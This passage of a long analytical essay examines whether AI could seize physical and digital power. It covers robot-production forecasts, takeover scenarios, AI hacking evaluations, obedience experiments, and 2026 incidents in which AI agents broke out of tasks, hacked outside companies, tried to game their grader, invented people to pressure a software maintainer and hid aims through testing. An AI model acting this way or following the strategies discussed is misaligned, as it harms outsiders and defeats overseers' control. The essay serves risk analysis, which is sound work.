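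### Waiting for people to build the robots

An AI could get around the problem Lee raises by waiting. People want robots that can repair power lines and replace servers, and many companies are trying to build them. If the AI behaved well in the meantime, it would eventually have the robots it needs for maintenance, legally built and paid for by other people.

Waiting has risks for the AI, though. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so the system would have to avoid retirement or count on its successors having the same aims. It would also have to hide those aims through every round of testing, while rival systems kept improving. These risks might lead an AI to act before it could maintain itself, which would give people a much better chance of stopping it.

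People could also restrict robots to keep an AI from maintaining its computers without human help. One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another preferred to let each on-site operator control up to ten repair robots and to ban control over the internet. The second rule would be much cheaper, but the first reader replied that inspectors can check a robot's dexterity more easily than they can detect a secret network connection. Either rule would have to apply almost everywhere, and breaking it could be very profitable.

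### How fast a robot economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how quickly machines could take over physical production once AI can do people's mental work. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because any system able to do every remote job could control a machine. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

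His estimate relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machinery used in aluminium smelting. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry has. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. The result has little practical use today, because a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. If factories could also make the workers, the limit on growth would be how long the whole system takes to copy itself.

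Binder applied this to American data from 2017 covering 402 industries and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Even with construction delays, output would double in well under two years. Ten doublings would multiply it about a thousand times. He assumes no new technology. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. He also argues that growth would not stop early on if a few jobs still required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

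The start would be slower because the existing economy has to build the first robots. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. More people might work in factories during this boom.

The calculation seems sound as an upper limit for an economy that spends everything it can on expansion and meets no serious opposition. It also assumes an AI that can do every job, including the awkward ones that Lee had in mind. It does show that physics and raw materials would not keep machines dependent on people for long if people chose to automate everything. In the first few years, people would still staff many of the factories, approve the building sites and control most of the electricity, so an AI that wanted this growth would have good reason to keep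 them happy during that time.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

The robot workforce is still tiny. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Adding the roughly 16,000 made in 2025 gives about 54,000, or one for every 90,000 people of working age.

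Most humanoid robots don't do the kind of work that would keep a data centre running. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down by use the 22,000 that Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year. Entertainment accounted for 33.6%, data collection and research for 27%, and guiding visitors for 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8% (about 2,800 robots) and logistics for 4.9% (about 1,100). Some humanoids now load machines and do assembly work in Chinese factories, but Counterpoint says manufacturing and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

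According to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the same six months and put industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two firms group the uses differently, and "commercial" presumably includes robots that greet customers in a shop but can't repair anything.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked what would happen if humanoid robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

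| Humanoid robots | Number |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 (Denain and Rivière) | about 16,000 |
| Shipped January to September 2026 (Counterpoint) | over 38,000 |
| Forecast for 2026 (Smart Analytics Global) | about 60,000 |
| Forecast for 2030 (Smart Analytics Global) | 500,000 |
| Yearly rate by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027 (Denain and Rivière) | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |

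Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. A superintelligence might therefore beat their figures, but it would still have to wait for factories. Humanoid production has been doubling about every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating this because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms are useful too, and the world made about 570,000 of them in 2025, but most are bolted to the floor and couldn't get to a broken power line.

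On these figures, an AI that got rid of people in 2026 would almost certainly lose its power supply soon afterwards. This outcome could be much less certain by the early 2030s, especially if the robots were concentrated in the places the AI needed to keep running.

### Starting again with two robots

Some people who worry about AI think it wouldn't need millions of robots, or even a working power grid. They imagine that everybody on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as von Neumann on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it can control remotely. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels, and build more robots out of scrap. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and the world's homes and data centres contain an enormous number of chips. The AI might take decades to learn to make new chips, but it would be under no time pressure. It could also use slower and simpler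 methods than those of today's chip industry, which were chosen for cheap mass production.

The solar panel answers the objection that the grid would fail, but wear is a harder problem. Suppose a robot works for two years before it breaks beyond repair. If it takes six months to build another, it can build four and the population grows quickly, but if it takes three years, it builds only two-thirds of a robot on average and the population dies out. Robots made from old car parts might also be worse at building robots than the factory-made originals were. Nobody has shown that any present robot could build even one copy of itself from scrap, so an AI with only two robots would be taking a huge gamble. It would have much better odds with a thousand robots in a well-stocked factory.

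The story also assumes that no people are left on the planet. Living people could take the solar panel off the roof. So a small foothold might be enough for an AI to outlast humanity, but it would do little to help the AI govern people.

### The physical steps in two takeover stories

Two of the best-known takeover scenarios, both from 2025, rely on human labour for much longer than their reputations suggest. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the worse one, a system with its own aims wins the trust of the American government, which is afraid of falling behind China. Officials set up special economic zones, investors pay for robot factories, and human workers do much of the early work under the AI's direction. The AI kills people only in 2030, after the robot economy no longer needs them. By then, people have supplied the money, land and legal authority, mostly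 because they were competing with one another.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, not a prediction. Sable escapes from the company that made it, gets money, and uses people who often don't know what they are working for. It then causes a pandemic, but it still needs some people to run the power stations and factories. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for labour, which gives Sable more of what it needs. It develops technology that lets it do without people only later.

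Both stories therefore accept Lee's point that an AI would depend on people at first, but they disagree with him about whether people would notice in time. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't need a secret factory because governments want the robots. The book relies more on deception, and its final step needs inventions that nobody has made, so Lee's doubts about time and materials apply more strongly to it. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that *AI 2027*'s schedule is also very fast, although the scenario assumes a superintelligence is directing the work.

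### Destroying is easier than ruling

An AI could do terrible damage long before it could run physical infrastructure. Wrecking a power grid is far easier than operating one for 20 years, because an attacker has to succeed only once, while an operator has to find fuel, parts and staff every day. Three of RAND's four requirements for extinction would still apply in some form to a lesser catastrophe, but the fourth, the AI's ability to survive without people, matters much less if it doesn't have to kill the remaining survivors.

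An AI that wants to survive has a strong reason not to attack the civilisation that keeps it running. This protects people only while the AI needs them and correctly understands what it depends on. It does not protect them from an AI that makes a mistake about the grid, or from one that a human group has directed to cause as much harm as possible.

An AI with the power to destroy could also use threats to make people obey, as Colossus did without any robots. If it credibly threatened a country's electricity, it could demand new servers and technicians to look after them. But if cutting the electricity would also cut off the AI's own power, the government might reasonably doubt that it would do so. The threat would be more believable once the AI had its own power supply.

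## Tests and incidents that show how far AI can seize computers

To threaten a country's electricity, an AI would first have to break into other people's computers and then stay in them. Breaking in usually relies on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed. Software makers issue patches to repair vulnerabilities, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, often without anyone opening an attachment. An attacker can use a worm to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

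Breaking into a computer is a separate skill from persistence, which is an intruder's ability to survive a restart, a change of passwords or an attempt to clean the machine. Some owners protect their most important computers with an air gap, meaning no cable or wireless link connects them to an outside network. An intruder then has to get a person or a device, such as a memory stick, across the gap.

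### Three worms and a bad update

Three worms and one accident, none of them involving AI, give a sense of scale.

| Event | Machines affected | Duration | How people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | about 6,000 | days | Researchers took the worm apart and shared fixes |
| Conficker, from November 2008 | roughly 5 to 15 million at its peak | years, with 1.7 million still infected in late 2011 | Owners installed patches, and a coalition blocked the worm's instructions |
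| Mirai, from August 2016 | about 600,000 at its peak | months, and copies still circulate | Owners restarted devices and changed passwords, and police caught the authors |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million | about ten days for nearly all of them | Technicians removed a faulty file, often one machine at a time |

The Morris worm, written by a graduate student at Cornell, infected perhaps a tenth of the internet, or 6,000 machines. Both figures are guesses, based on an estimated 60,000 connected machines and an estimated infection rate of 10%. Administrators at some sites disconnected their machines to keep the worm out, so they couldn't receive the emails explaining how to remove it.

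The Conficker worm comes closest to a takeover of computers because it lasted. It infected millions of machines even though Microsoft had issued the necessary patch about a month before the worm appeared. But it held only about 1% of the world's PCs, and its operators did little with them beyond sending some spam and selling fake antivirus software.

The Mirai worm infected cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. In October 2016, its attack on a single company, Dyn, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the worm often reinfected it within minutes unless the owner changed the password.

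The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker. The company, which sells security software, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Crashed machines couldn't download a repair, so technicians had to visit many of them in person. Microsoft estimated that the update hit less than 1% of Windows machines. In the 78 minutes it was available, one trusted supplier affected about as many computers as Conficker did in months, but nobody gained control of them.

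In each of these cases, once defenders understood one piece of software, the same fix worked nearly everywhere. A group of AI agents could change its approach when a defence worked, so recovery may be harder than it was in these cases.

### How well models hack in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the length of hacking task a model can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

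The test then became too easy for two models. The six longest tasks would take an expert between eight and twelve hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process. AISI had few human timings for those tasks, so the pace of improvement is uncertain, but the models are clearly improving. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

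A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, which a single task doesn't test. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. These networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with some access to the network.

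AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with modern protections and no deliberately planted route through it. The model has to gain administrator control of the research department's computers without login details or advice on how to proceed.

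AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved this cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. This improvement between models is a good reason not to take comfort from what a current model can't do.

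Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many caveats in AISI's technical report. The most important is that the network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. In a well-run company, 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The 23 successes were also all against the same network, so they are limited evidence about other networks.

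In some ways, the simulated company was harder to attack than a real one, because it had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, which real attackers rely on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He added that the test doesn't show the models could evade a capable security team.

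Tests on real products show more modest abilities. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gives them goals to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings people gave the challenges evidently don't match how difficult they are for the models.

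### Who can use these abilities

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI released the model the next month but restricted its most powerful cyber functions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

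AISI and the labs usually switch such safeguards off when they test for maximum ability, so ordinary customers don't get the model that solved Zero Energy. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI watches for customers who keep trying. But The Decoder reports that AISI's testers found a trick in six hours that got past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

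In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own hardware, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

None of these safeguards would necessarily stop an AI acting for itself inside the company that built it. Most of the incidents of 2026 began inside such companies, where staff test models with the filters off.

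### The agents that broke out of their tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", in which its AI system hacked into another AI company on its own (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had reached the internet without permission, according to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026).

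Amodei later wrote that the agents had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective". In his account, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs a rival company, and "fanatically devoted" is an interpretation, but he also admits that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. The attempt to hack the grader suggests that the agents were trying to get a good mark, not to govern, but it is still worrying that they would break into another company's computers in the process.

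AISI had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes how staff ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the filters off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

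The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. They stopped everything within about an hour, and the investigation has found no real-world harm. AISI writes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being alert, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

An agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Nobody had told them to work together. This is a small example, but it undermines the assumption that separate copies in a swarm would have no way to coordinate.

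AISI urges caution about the rest. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also couldn't tell to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional. In October, it replayed the scenario for a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

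Newer models have not clearly improved on this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In September, AISI found that Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations. The results could both be right, because most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anybody.

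### A false tip and a slow reply

Anthropic found four earlier incidents in its own cyber tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a partner's set-up had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its records for more incidents and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Using one Claude model to look for misconduct by others is practical, but they could share a blind spot that hides some misconduct.

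On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

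The police were angrier about the delay than about the tip, which Claude sent on 18 July and nobody at Anthropic noticed for 72 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, adds that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there. The executive counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected outsiders, and puts the true total above 80. His firm has an interest in a high number, but the delays are troubling regardless, because an agent can stay in a system much more easily when nobody is looking, and these agents weren't trying hard to hide.

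### Attacks with people behind them

People directed the most expensive attack of the autumn. The Record reported in November that thieves had taken about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

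The theft shows a different way for AI to weaken computer security. An AI tool with access to a company's systems can be fooled, much as an employee can, and the thieves took advantage of this. An AI attacker could presumably do the same, in which case every firm becomes a little easier to take over as it hands more work to AI agents.

A month later, a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, disrupted online services from 27 November. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some were still offline a week later. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not named the attackers. Benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

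The NCSC had already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the weaknesses involved were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, the damage outside the laboratory has come from old methods used faster, even though the tests show that models can do more.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

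In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned of a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, holding the internet with a "persistent botnet". He gave a timeframe of six to twelve months, which would end between March and September 2027 if counted from the essay's publication on 12 September 2026.

Some security specialists think the danger is already here. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today, because they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Both were talking about damage, while Amodei's claim is about control. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and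 very expensive, even for AI agents, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies.

Some simple arithmetic shows what "persistent" demands. Suppose a swarm captures the same number of machines every day and each stays captured for the same number of days. Once captures and recoveries balance, the size of the botnet is:

*machines captured per day × days each one stays captured*

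If the swarm captures 500,000 machines a day and owners take 20 days to clean them, it holds ten million machines, about as many as Conficker did. To hold a billion, it would have to keep capturing 50 million a day, or nearly 600 every second. If owners cleaned their machines in two days, the swarm would need to capture ten times as many. A fast worm could exceed these numbers, but only for a short time.

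The variety Dhamani describes limits how many computers an attack can seize. A vulnerability in one kind of router doesn't help an attacker get into a phone. Past worms could infect only machines with one of the few weaknesses they were written to exploit. AI agents are less limited, because a model that can find its own way through Zero Energy can look for a different weakness in each network it enters. Variety would then make an attack slower and more expensive but would not stop it. The suppliers Madduluri describes are an exception to this variety, because thousands of otherwise different companies run the same product, as CrowdStrike showed.

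The cost may be lower than Dhamani suggests. At $168 each, breaking into a million company networks like Zero Energy would cost $168 million, less than 3% of what the Binance thieves took. Defended networks would surely cost more, because many attempts would fail. But Rob T. Lee's "leash", the agents' need for models and computing power, mainly limits break-ins. Once a machine is in a botnet, an ordinary program can keep it there, as Conficker did for years without any intelligence. The agents would have to return when defenders did something unexpected, and alert defenders might do so constantly.

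Patching reduces both numbers in the formula. The NCSC now wants organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect any internet-facing machine that nobody can patch. Conficker gives reason to doubt that many will do so. Many of the cameras and routers that Mirai targeted never get a patch, and their owners wouldn't know how to install one.

Defenders also use AI. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC says the British government is using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes two other uses, detecting intruders and responding automatically. If AI made attackers capture ten times as many machines a day and made owners clean them ten times as fast, a botnet would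 stay the same size. AI companies restrict their strongest models, so trusted defenders can also search for flaws some months before an open model gives everyone the same ability, though this helps only the defenders who use that time. A BCS interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for defence and those that can't.

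A single company or hospital can also disconnect from the internet while it cleans its machines, although Vermeer's study for RAND found no reliable way to shut down the whole internet. The organization loses its online services while disconnected, and that loss could become very large if a swarm came back after every reconnection.

All this makes Amodei's literal claim look unlikely. A swarm would need to keep capturing machines of every kind faster than billions of owners, phone companies and software makers could stop it and recover them. A botnet of tens of millions of machines, run by agents that adapt, is much more plausible by late 2027. So is damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, because a swarm could do that much harm without controlling any machine for long. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel rightly complained in September that Amodei had not shown the steps from concept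 to reality, but by December two models had solved a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for much longer.

### Machines that control other machines

An industrial control system is a set of computers that opens valves, runs pumps or switches power lines. Breaking into one takes ordinary hacking, but making the equipment do what the attacker wants also requires understanding the particular plant.

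Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, shows how much preparation it can take to sabotage machinery through computers. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Its makers, widely believed to be American and Israeli agencies, began work years earlier, needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges of the same type. They also had to get it onto computers that were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers but left almost all of them unharmed, because it was programmed to attack only one particular arrangement of machines. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

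In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending some six months inside the electricity companies' networks. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand.

AISI tests this kind of attack with a seven-step simulation called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. In earlier attempts, Mythos and GPT-5.5 had failed on the office computers they needed to get through first, and never reached the control system. These results give little support to the hope that industrial equipment will stop a model, but they don't refute it, because a seven-step simulation leaves out most of what Stuxnet's developers had to learn about Natanz.

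AI could shorten the preparation for an attack by reading manuals and writing code. It could less easily shorten the work that requires a plant's private drawings or a row of centrifuges to practise on, although it might steal the drawings. Defence is also difficult because operators can rarely stop a power station to install a patch and, according to GCHQ's interview with BCS, many control systems were not designed with security in mind. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency's forecast is specifically about ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays.

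### From the computer to its owner

Ransomware is the best evidence on whether seizing computers makes people obey. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. Within a day, it met the criminals' demand and paid about $4.4 million. The criminals' unlocking tool was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. Fuel was moving again after five days, and the FBI later recovered more than half of the ransom.

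Colonial obeyed only a single demand when it paid the ransom, and it paid to get free of the attackers. A ruler needs people to keep obeying. To get that from Colonial, an attacker would have had to stop the company from ever restoring its machines while the FBI looked for him. Each week without those machines would also have given the company more reason to run the pipeline by hand. The British pensions ministry kept paying pensions even though it lost some online services for at least a week, and it is hard to see what orders the attackers could have made it follow.

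A hijacked computer could be more useful to an AI if the owner never noticed. Conficker's operators controlled millions of machines but didn't know what to do with most of them. An AI could read the messages on every one, learn who owed money to whom and who trusted whom, and write to people from accounts they knew. A clerk who pays an invoice because it came from the finance director's real address has obeyed the intruder without deciding to obey a machine. This method needs thousands of well-chosen computers rather than the entire internet, and it fails once enough people phone to check that the messages are real.

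## Experiments on whether people obey and believe machines

Psychologists have tested how people respond when they know that an order or advice comes from a machine. Most of the work on orders is based on experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, in which a person gave the orders.

### Milgram's shocks

Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory and learning. An experimenter in a lab coat asked each of them to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner was an actor who cried out but received no shocks. If a volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice; you must go on." In the baseline version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

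Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to the maximum shock, and found that 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) did so. Some versions resemble situations that an AI giving orders might face.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
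| Baseline | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The experimenter went away and left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The experimenter went away and left a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

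An AI without a body is most like the experimenter who left the room, and people obeyed him much less. Dolinski, a psychologist at SWPS University in Poland, later tested four groups of 40 people and also found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room. Some of Milgram's volunteers only pretended to continue after the experimenter left, which would be harder to do in front of a camera. But in the version at the top of the table, where the volunteers' own part was to read out words, nearly everyone went along with the shocks. Someone planning a crime can often divide it into similarly harmless parts.

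Obedience in these experiments does not seem to have depended much on Yale's prestige, though people sometimes dismiss the results on that ground. When Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible link to the university, 19 of 40 people still went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. That difference could easily be chance, since the Yale number fell from 26 to 20 when Milgram merely hired different actors. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting's prestige. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites later research in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a marketing test.

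So a laboratory doesn't seem to need a famous name. But all these people had agreed to take part in a study, and somebody was visibly responsible for it. An AI that contacted a stranger would have neither advantage.

Researchers have also questioned Milgram's original data. Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, concluded from his archive that only about half of his volunteers fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of those who believed it disobeyed. Recordings show that the experimenter went well beyond his four scripted replies. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience and presented the result as a discovery about human nature. These are good reasons not to quote 62.5% as the share of people who would seriously hurt a stranger when told to. The problems matter less for studies that compare a human and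 a machine in the same set-up, because suspicious volunteers should turn up in both groups.

### A small robot and a boring job

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, made this comparison with a boring task instead of shocks. They asked people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, and told them twice that they could quit at any time. The experimenter urged on anyone who tried to quit, and ended the session early only if the participant objected five times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of people kept going when the experimenter was a human in a lab coat, and 46% when it was a Nao, a friendly-looking humanoid robot the size of a small child. The groups were very small, as these rates correspond to 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13.

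A hidden person operated the robot, but participants believed they were helping the engineering department test an advanced AI. Some argued with the robot. Cormier and colleagues noted that people might take a strange order for a malfunction, or treat the humans behind the robot as the real authority. Either reaction would make it hard to say whom the 46% were obeying.

In a follow-up, *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of people kept obeying a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent independence made a detectable difference. How much authority people thought it had seemed to matter more, which suggests that software may not need a face to have authority.

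In 2025, SWPS University reported a smaller gap from a study of tedious work, in which 63% of participants obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human. Those working for the robot were also slower and did the job less well. Young and Cormier (2014) suggested in *Can robots be managers, too?* that robots might take over some of managers' simpler tasks, but on this evidence their staff would put in less effort. An AI ruler could tolerate some of this, but it would add to the friction that Adam Elkus describes.

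Researchers at the same university also ran a version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20 (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*). Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed every button. With so few people, the true rate of obedience in each group could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the robot might have been considerably less effective than the professor, and the study could have missed the difference.

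For ethical reasons, the shocks in the Polish experiment stopped at 150 volts, the tenth button. The psychologist Jerry Burger, who introduced that limit, calculated that in one version of Milgram's experiment, 79% of the people who went past 150 volts continued to 450. The 90% who reached 150 volts in the Polish experiment therefore can't be compared with the 62.5% who reached 450 in Milgram's. Nobody has tested whether people would go on to 450 volts for a robot.

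### Following a robot through smoke

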